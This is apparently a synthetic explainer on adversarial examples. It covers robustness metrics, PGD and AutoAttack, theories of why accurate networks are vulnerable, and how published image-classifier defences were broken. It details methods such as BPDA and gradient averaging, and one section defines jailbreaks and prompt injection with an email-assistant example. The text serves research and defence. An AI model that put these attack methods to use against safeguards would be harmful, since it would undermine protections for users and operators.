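# Adversarial examples: can AI systems be made robust when attacks cannot all be prevented?

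## What is an adversarial example, and what would count as protection?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or composed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in image classifiers, programs that assign pictures labels such as "cat" or "truck". It also affects spam filters, malware detectors and the language models behind chatbots.

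The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They worked out whether raising or lowering each colour value in a photograph would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. Then they moved every value in the harmful direction by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looked the same to a human eye, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in a later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

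The direction of the change matters far more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested random and deliberately computed changes on images of handwritten digits. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified. Changes about a sixteenth as large, computed to make a particular network fail, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

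### Spam, malware and ostriches

The problem is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. The filters were linear, which meant that they in effect added up a score for each word in an email. A few well-chosen changes to the wording got a message past them and left it readable.

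*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, a 2013 conference paper put online in 2017) gave a general method for attacking more complicated classifiers. Biggio and colleagues tested it mainly on a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing a keyword tends to corrupt the file, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier.

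Neural networks seemed much harder to fool in the same test, but this was because the attack stalled. It followed the gradient (the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest), and the network's score was nearly flat for most malicious files. When the team added a term that pushed each file towards resembling legitimate ones, the attack worked again. This is an early case of what researchers now call gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to an attacker but the classifier's errors remain.

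Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in the same year. They altered a series of images until AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled them all "ostrich". Some altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

### The formal condition

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is another list of 3,072 numbers, which the attacker adds to $x$.

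To say that a perturbation is "small" one needs a measure of size, a norm. Two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the rules allow. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, sets ε for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2.

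An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the L∞ budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 values at once by up to 8 steps each. If every value moves that far, the L2 size of the change is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. But the L2 budget would let an attacker shift a single value by half its range. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids, so a claim that a defence is robust is ambiguous unless it names the norm.

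An attack on an image $x$ with correct label $y$ succeeds if it finds a perturbation for which

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x+\delta$ must still be a valid image. The definition takes for granted that nothing within the budget changes what the picture really shows. For budgets like these that is a fair assumption, and Croce and colleagues use thresholds that earlier researchers chose to satisfy it.

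Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is stricter: an image counts only if the model gets it right under every perturbation within the budget. Over $n$ test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f(x_j+\delta)_c = y_j \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\Big].$$

A network can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

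### Why a test can only bound robustness from above

The words "for all" make this definition hard to check. Even if an attacker may change each colour value only in whole steps, up to 8 either way, a single CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so nobody knows a general method that stays fast as the problem grows.

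Random sampling does not help much in finding rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

In practice, researchers estimate robust accuracy by running attacks. If an attack finds a working perturbation, the image is not robustly classified. If it finds none, the image may be robustly classified or the attack may have been too weak. The images that survive therefore include all the robust ones and possibly some others, so their share is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack can only lower this bound. On the 2021 leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 entry scored 66.58% under the standard test and 66.56% once its developers' additional attack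 was counted, a difference of two images in ten thousand. When the original test is weak, the correction can be most of the score. Certified defences give a lower bound by proving for particular images that no perturbation within the budget changes the output.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network. The attack leaves the network alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

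1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, and move each value a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project back into the allowed set. Under an L∞ budget this means that any value more than ε away from its original goes back to exactly ε away, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1 returns to the nearest end of it.
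4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, and check whether the label has changed.

In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, θ stands for the network's parameters and Π is the projection. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value that keeps moving the same way reaches the limit after four rounds, and from then on the projection holds it there. The panda attack is the one-step version, with α equal to ε. Biggio and colleagues already had both the gradient step and the projection in 2013.

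Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by running it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, but granted that isolated perturbations with higher loss might exist.

That was somewhat optimistic about PGD as people ran it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two common causes of failure, the fixed step size and the usual loss function. If a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. In one published model the gradient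 had vanished almost everywhere, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to get a much more accurate, and much lower, measurement of its robustness.

Their remedy is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. Croce and Hein applied the suite to over 50 models from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

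AutoAttack is the standard test behind RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, proposed it as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench excludes types of models on which standard attacks tend to give unreliable results, such as those that behave randomly or have zero gradients. A good AutoAttack score is therefore decent evidence that an ordinary network is robust, but much weaker evidence for unusual models like these.

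### Threat models

Every figure above depends on assumptions about what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and can access, and which changes to the input are permitted. These assumptions are called the threat model. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false.

Attacks differ in their goals and in which changes to the input are permitted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "ostrich". In malware detection, the only error that matters may be labelling a malicious program as harmless. A malware author also has no reason to keep the changes small, as long as the program still does its damage.

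As for knowledge, a white-box attack has full access to the model's internals, including its gradients. A black-box attack can only send inputs and observe outputs. Black-box attackers often train a substitute model of their own, attack that, and hope that the result transfers. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, images built against one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, and only 6.6% in the reverse direction, so transfer is real but patchy. (The changes were about as small as they could be, which does not favour transfer.)

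An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Carlini and colleagues insist on testing defences against such attacks. They follow a principle that cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century, that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key. Designing adaptive attacks takes human judgement. After breaking thirteen published defences, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that no automatic procedure can design them, which limits what AutoAttack can establish about a defence.

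### From pixels to prompts

Attacks on language models, and defenses against them, have to be described in looser terms. Developers add guardrails, which are rules, filters or trained refusals meant to keep a model from forbidden outputs or actions. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user, acting as the attacker, writes to get the model to break its developer's rules, for example by placing a forbidden request inside a story. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against the intent of its user, who is usually the victim.

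Both fit the definition of an adversarial example, but much of the mathematics doesn't apply. The attacker can write the whole text from scratch, so there may be no original input to stay close to, and there is no natural ε. There also isn't always a single correct answer to compare the output with, so somebody has to judge whether it was forbidden. Researchers therefore usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts (or of attacked tasks) in which the attacker reaches the goal. Like measured robust accuracy, this rate depends on how hard the testers tried.

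### Four things that "robust" can mean

A statement such as "this model is robust" can make any of four claims, and they call for different evidence.

- The model resists known attacks. Testers ran a list of attacks and the attacks failed. This is easy to check and easy to overrate, particularly if nobody adapted the attacks to the defence.
- The model resists every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This was the aim that Mądry and colleagues set. One counterexample refutes the claim for the input concerned, and only a proof can establish it. The counterexample has to respect the budget: if a defence promises safety up to an L2 size of 1.5, an attack that goes beyond this may show that the promise is of little practical use, but it does not break it.
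- The model resists every attack of any kind. A defence that achieved this would be a complete defence. For an image classifier it would have to cover rotations, changes of colour and whatever else leaves the object recognisable. For a language model it would mean that no text whatsoever draws out a forbidden output.
- The surrounding system stays safe when an attack on the model succeeds. Suppose that an email assistant reads a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's files to a stranger, and the model obeys. If the software around it cannot send anything without the user's approval, and the user declines, the files stay where they are.

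The claim about a budget does not cover an attacker who ignores it. Carlini and colleagues still defend work on small L2 and L∞ perturbations, arguing that a model that fails against these will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Whether the claim about the system is true depends on what the model has permission to do and what checks its output must pass. The system can be safe even if every attacker can fool the model, as long as the model's errors lead to nothing dangerous. If a single error can do serious harm, even excellent robust accuracy may not be enough to make the system safe.

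## Why do accurate models have adversarial examples at all?

Researchers have not agreed on why a network with high accuracy on clean inputs can have zero accuracy under attack. One explanation is that thousands of tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the network's output. Another is that the training images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. A third, from 2026, is that networks assign far too many inputs to each class. Each explanation suggests different defenses.

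### Thousands of tiny changes

Early speculation blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear.

Take the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$. Suppose that it has 3,072 inputs, like a CIFAR-10 image, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that an attacker may change each input by ε = 8/255. The attacker does best by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes then push the score the same way:

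$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96.$$

If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift (one standard deviation) is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017.$$

The two perturbations are exactly the same size, but the chosen one is about 55 times as effective. On a 224-by-224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the ratio would be 388. In general, with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the worst shift is $\varepsilon m n$. It grows with the number of inputs although no single change gets any larger. (This assumes that the weights don't shrink as the images grow. If they shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the worst shift still grows, but only as $\sqrt{n}$.)

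Designers build deep networks from parts that behave in nearly linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that one step along the sign of the gradient should therefore be enough to fool these networks. On images of handwritten digits, a single step of size ε = 0.25 gave one deep network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The failure does not require depth, since the error rate of a plain linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

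If this account is right, less linear models should be more robust, and Goodfellow and colleagues reported that one less linear type, radial basis function networks, did resist attacks better. Adding random noise to the training images should help little, because random changes mostly cancel out, and networks trained this way still got 86% to 90% of the attacked digits wrong. Adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked versions of its own training inputs, reduced the error rate to 17.9%, though only against the one-step attack.

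On this account, attacks should also get easier as images get larger. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested this on the same images at different resolutions. On one dataset, the mean squared change needed for an attack was about fifteen times smaller at a resolution of 400 than at 64. But this is weak evidence for linearity in particular, since the paper leaves open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or something specific to neural networks.

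Other evidence goes against the linear account. Many image networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions, and the network is exactly linear within each region but changes slope at the borders. On a strict reading of the linear account, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found many borders between them, and more in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. That seems fair if the assumption is exact linearity, but counting borders doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each one, and many slight changes would leave the sum roughly intact.

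*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that less linear classifiers, the proposed cure, have not turned out to be more robust. Salvatore and colleagues add that multi-step attacks work better than single-step ones, which linearity alone doesn't explain. The arithmetic of the linear account is surely part of the explanation, but it describes real networks only roughly.

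### Patterns that predict well and break easily

The linear account explains how a faint pattern spread over a whole image can change a score a lot, but not why training would give that pattern any weight. Ilyas and colleagues argue that training does so because the pattern really does help predict the label.

They call any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image a feature. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if its value tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the attacker has made the worst change within the budget:

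$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can alter it so that it predicts a wrong label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the presence of a tail over an invisible texture that predicts the label equally well.

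To show that such features exist in real datasets, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained an ordinary network, which reached a clean accuracy of 95.3%.
2. For every training image they chose a target class. In one version of the experiment they chose it at random, and in another they always took the next class on the list, so that every dog, for instance, got the target "frog".
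3. They used PGD to alter the image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, so that the network would assign it to the target class.
4. They replaced the image's label with the target class. To a human eye the result was a collection of ordinary pictures with the wrong labels.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures and labels alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

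The network trained with random targets scored 63.3%, and the one trained with next-class targets scored 43.7%. Guessing would score 10%. On a version of ImageNet (a large photo collection) with nine broad classes, the scores were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

So the perturbations must have carried information about what real frogs and trucks look like. If they had only exploited quirks of the original network, a new network could not have learned anything from them that applied to real photographs.

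A perturbation towards "frog" might add a little visible frog to the image, which a network could then learn from. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a check by Gabriel Goh which found that such leakage can account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. Leakage is much less of a concern in the next-class version, where everything a human can see in the training images points to the wrong label. A network that learned to call dog-shaped things "frog" would get the test images of dogs wrong. The next-class score of 43.7% is therefore more impressive than the higher score with random targets.

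Several research groups published comments on the paper in the journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially sceptical commentators could not refute the experiment, and they ended up replicating and extending it.

Non-robust features also help explain why attacks transfer from one model to another. Networks that learn from similar photographs pick up similar features, so a change that flips them in one network tends to flip them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class dataset. The designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by attacks on the original network.

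### Can one clean the data?

If non-robust features are the cause, a model should become robust once using them no longer helps it in training. It would probably lose some accuracy, because the features are useful. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove these features from the data. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it until the two had nearly the same internal representation in an adversarially trained network. The altered image therefore had mainly those features of the training image that a robust network uses. They then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way, without attacks.

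| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data gave the network some robustness, which is good evidence that the data are part of the cause. But training on filtered images is a poor defense. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the test at 8/255 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ordinary training on filtered images gave a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features, which they found were still present in the filtered images.

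Crawford and colleagues also examined adversarial examples that the features account doesn't cover. Ilyas and colleagues had conceded that some exist, including perturbations constructed by Preetum Nakkiran that fool one network, don't transfer to others and contain nothing useful for training a new network. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs". To identify them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. A perturbation that also changes the copies' outputs probably uses features of the data; otherwise, it exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network.

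The bugs are fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts to images attacked with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary attacked images kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, but the network returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time for images built not to transfer. Against an undefended network, a sizeable share of successful attacks with very small budgets exploited bugs, while attacks with larger budgets mostly used features. A complete defence would have to deal with both, and cleaning the data would not remove the bugs because they do not come from the data.

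### Too many images count as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues look at the whole set of images that a network would confidently call, say, a cat. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

$$\text{PM}_c = \{\,x \in [0,1]^{3072} \;:\; p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\},$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90% confident. The results for an undefended network still look like noise.

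They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along independent directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along only one direction, and 3,072 if they vary equally along all 3,072. It was about 3,060 for an undefended CIFAR-10 network. For the natural photographs in a class, it was about 10, and another method that compares distances between neighbouring samples gave about 20. For full-size ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 dimensions, the estimates were over 130,000 for the network and roughly 20 for the photographs.

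Their hypothesis is that the cat set spreads through so much of the space of images that every picture of a dog has a "cat" right beside it. They support this with a toy model, in which the set is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) with $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$ dimensions. For a random image and an ellipsoid with a random centre, the expected squared distance between them is approximately

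$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The sixths arise because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. Two random CIFAR-10-sized images are therefore at a squared distance of about 512. In the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness, nothing closes the gap, and this gives the first term. In the other $d$ directions the ellipsoid reaches out towards the image, and the second term is whatever gap remains. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid with a large radius is still at a squared distance of about 509. For a full-dimensional one, Salvatore and colleagues report about 50.

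They also tested the idea on 18 real networks with robust accuracies from 0% upwards. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random noise was further from those sets. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had about 250 dimensions by the participation ratio. In a few classes with unusually low dimension, between 80 and 140 in one network, the samples began to look recognisably like horses, dogs and deer. If the hypothesis is right, making models robust requires reducing the dimension of these sets to about that of natural images.

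### How far the third account holds up

The result for the 18 networks is a correlation. Nobody trained them to have a lower dimension, and they differed in many other ways, including their design and training. Adversarial training could plausibly cause both the robustness and the lower dimension.

The toy model's distances are too large to explain adversarial examples. Changing every colour value by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of only about 3, but the toy model leaves a gap of about 50. For the radii that Salvatore and colleagues used, the formula gives about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which is still too large. The gap depends on the ellipsoid's size as well as its dimension. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 1 would be almost as far from a random image as another random image is.

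Measuring dimension from samples that start as noise is also a problem, because random noise varies equally in every direction and so already has a participation ratio of 3,072. The paper's distance measurements show that an undefended network needs only a slight change to the noise to classify it confidently. The samples remain almost pure noise, so a ratio near 3,060 is almost inevitable. A robust network needs a bigger change, which gives the samples more in common and can lower the ratio. The dimension and distance results may therefore both reflect that a robust network's output is harder to change. Salvatore and colleagues found that starting from photographs gives similar distances, but that check didn't cover dimension.

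The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the 10 to 20 dimensions describe photographs, which are a small part of what a human would accept as a cat. A cat photograph with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions is still obviously a cat. So strictly speaking, the set of images humans accept as cats has full dimension too, and the interesting difference is how far each set extends.

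A lower dimension would almost certainly not be enough for robustness by itself. The definition depends on a confidence of 90%, whereas an attack only has to change the top label. Dividing all of a network's scores by a large enough constant would lower its confidence until few or no images passed the threshold, but the top labels would stay the same, so every adversarial example would still work.

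Salvatore and colleagues claim only that a lower dimension is necessary for robustness, and their evidence for this is suggestive. But one of their networks has a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though its sets have between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class. A good deal of robustness is evidently compatible with nearly full dimension, though near-perfect robustness may still require a lower one. A more direct test would be to train networks for lower dimension, without showing them any attacked images, and see whether their robust accuracy rises.

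### Interference inside the network

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions if it lets their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. One standard network, for instance, has to distinguish 1,000 classes of image with 512 internal dimensions. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ (of length 1), then the network's reading of feature $j$ is

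$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features, and it stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that natural images never produce, so that the interference adds up. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, but applied to features inside the network instead of to pixels.

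In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea by intervening, which the study of 18 networks did not do. They built toy networks that had to fit 100 features into 20 internal units. Changing the data so that the networks packed in more features made them more vulnerable, apart from a dip at one arrangement. Training the toy networks adversarially reduced this packing, or superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only whether changing robustness affects superposition, because nobody has a method for changing superposition directly in a real network. More robust versions showed signs of less superposition.

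*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. In small synthetic networks, the attacks PGD found almost perfectly matched the optimal attacks derived from the paper's theory, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match). This is unsurprising for the basic synthetic network, which is linear, so the optimal attack follows the gradient, as PGD does. The result on transfer is more informative. As the networks' internal arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%.

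Gorton and Lewis expect that, if superposition is the main cause, a network can become robust only by storing fewer features in the same space and losing whatever the dropped features contributed. They accept that there may be other causes, and they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

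## Why have so many published defences been broken?

Researchers have written hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers without agreeing on why the classifiers fail. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis showed more than thirty of the peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. Many of these defences had masked the classifier's gradients, which kept the usual attacks from finding its errors but did not correct them.

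### Losing the gradient and getting it back

A defence can hide the gradient that PGD follows, by design or by accident, and attackers have found ways to recover it.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations* (2016), makes a network's gradients vanish by making it overconfident. During training, the designer divides all of the network's scores by a constant, say 100, before turning them into probabilities. A second network is trained with the same division to reproduce those probabilities, and the designer then removes the division. If the second network scores "cat" 500 points above "dog", the odds in favour of "cat" are $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, with the division and $e^{500}$ to 1 without it. At such extreme odds, the gradient of the usual loss vanishes. Multiplying any network's scores by a large constant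 has the same effect. An attacker can avoid this problem by using the raw scores instead of the probabilities, as Carlini and Wagner do in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

Other defences clean the image before the network processes it, for instance by rounding its colours to fewer levels. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the network, the defended classifier is $f(g(x))$, and the chain rule multiplies the gradient of $f$ by the slope of $g$. A rounding function is a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so the product is useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, run the cleaning step as usual but compute the gradient as if it had a slope of 1:

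$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

This works because a cleaning step has to leave ordinary pictures nearly unchanged, or accuracy on them would suffer. So $g(x) \approx x$, and 1 is a reasonable guess at the slope. The guess makes each iteration of the attack slightly wrong, so the attacker needs more iterations. If a step with no usable slope does more than clean the image, the attacker substitutes the slope of a smooth function that resembles it. The general method is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

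Some defences add randomness, such as resizing the picture by a random amount each time. A single gradient then describes only one random draw. The attacker averages over many:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)),$$

where each $t_i$ is one random version of the transformation. Following this average leads to an image that fools the classifier on most draws.

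Purification defences use a generative model, a network that has learned what real pictures look like, to move the input towards a plausible picture over many rounds. The gradient of this loop is a product with one factor per round. Over fifty rounds, factors of 0.5 would shrink the gradient by a factor of about $10^{15}$, and factors of 2 would enlarge it by as much. The attacker can avoid this gradient by treating the loop as a cleaning step and using BPDA, or by searching only among pictures that the generative model can produce, which an ideal loop would leave unchanged.

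### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to the papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. There were nine, counting one detection method that its developers had not meant as a full defence. Seven relied on masked gradients. Six of those failed completely and one partly, under the threat models that the papers themselves had chosen. These are some of the results:

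| Defence | What blocks the gradient | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Conversion to ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Conversion to ones and zeros | 80% | 30% |
| Image cleaning, strongest version | Steps without a usable slope, some of them random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
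| PixelDefend | A long purification loop | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding was a defence based on the linear account of adversarial examples. It replaces each colour value with a row of digits, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and its designers hoped that this would break the network's near-linearity. Combined with adversarial training, it was less robust than adversarial training alone, because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training. The original paper contained a clue to this problem. Images built to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, whereas the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%, although an attack that uses more information about the network should do at least as well.

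The developers of random resizing had dismissed as computationally impossible an attack that averaged over more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and made the classifier output the label they had chosen in advance every time, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

Defense-GAN, a purification defence for handwritten digits, failed only partially, with the new attack succeeding 45% of the time. In theory the attack should always have worked. It failed on the remaining images because the purification was imperfect and altered images it should have left unchanged, and such a flaw is a weak basis for security.

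The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the level claimed for it. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255.

### Adaptive tests that missed

By 2020, developers were testing nearly all their new defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless lowered the accuracy of all thirteen defences they examined, using only existing attack tools. They attributed the failures to how developers had tested their defences, often by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out what needed to change.

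One defence looked so careful that the researchers testing it expected it to survive. It used a separate detector for each class, trained adversarially, and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. Its developers' attack used much of its perturbation budget to raise the scores of all the wrong-class detectors, even though only the detector for the predicted class matters. A stronger attack tried the wrong classes one at a time, raising only that class's detector score. It cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. The second version was still fairly robust, though less so than ordinary adversarial training.

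k-winners-take-all, another of the thirteen, breaks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the largest values (10% of them in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values win, so the loss jumps between plateaus, and the gradient on one plateau gives no hint of where the next one lies. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image. This smoothed out the jumps and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Without the defence the same kind of training gives substantial robustness, so the defence had made things worse.

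RobustBench lists a different network with the same defence. Its accuracy is 18.50% under AutoAttack, but the same unmodified network scores only 7.40% under stronger tests. Those tests mainly added thirty runs of the gradient-free Square Attack from different starting points.

Even a small correction to a defence's score can erase its apparent gain. MeanSparse is an operator added to a trained network to suppress small deviations of its internal features from their averages. On one of the strongest CIFAR-10 models, it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. With BPDA, the score fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the same model scores without MeanSparse, so an apparent gain of 1.6 points became a loss of 0.6. Another defence added a new final block to the model that led the 2021 leaderboard at 66.56%, and seemed to raise its score to 71.28%. Images built against the original model then reduced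 the new model's score to 64.20%.

### Rejecting instead of classifying

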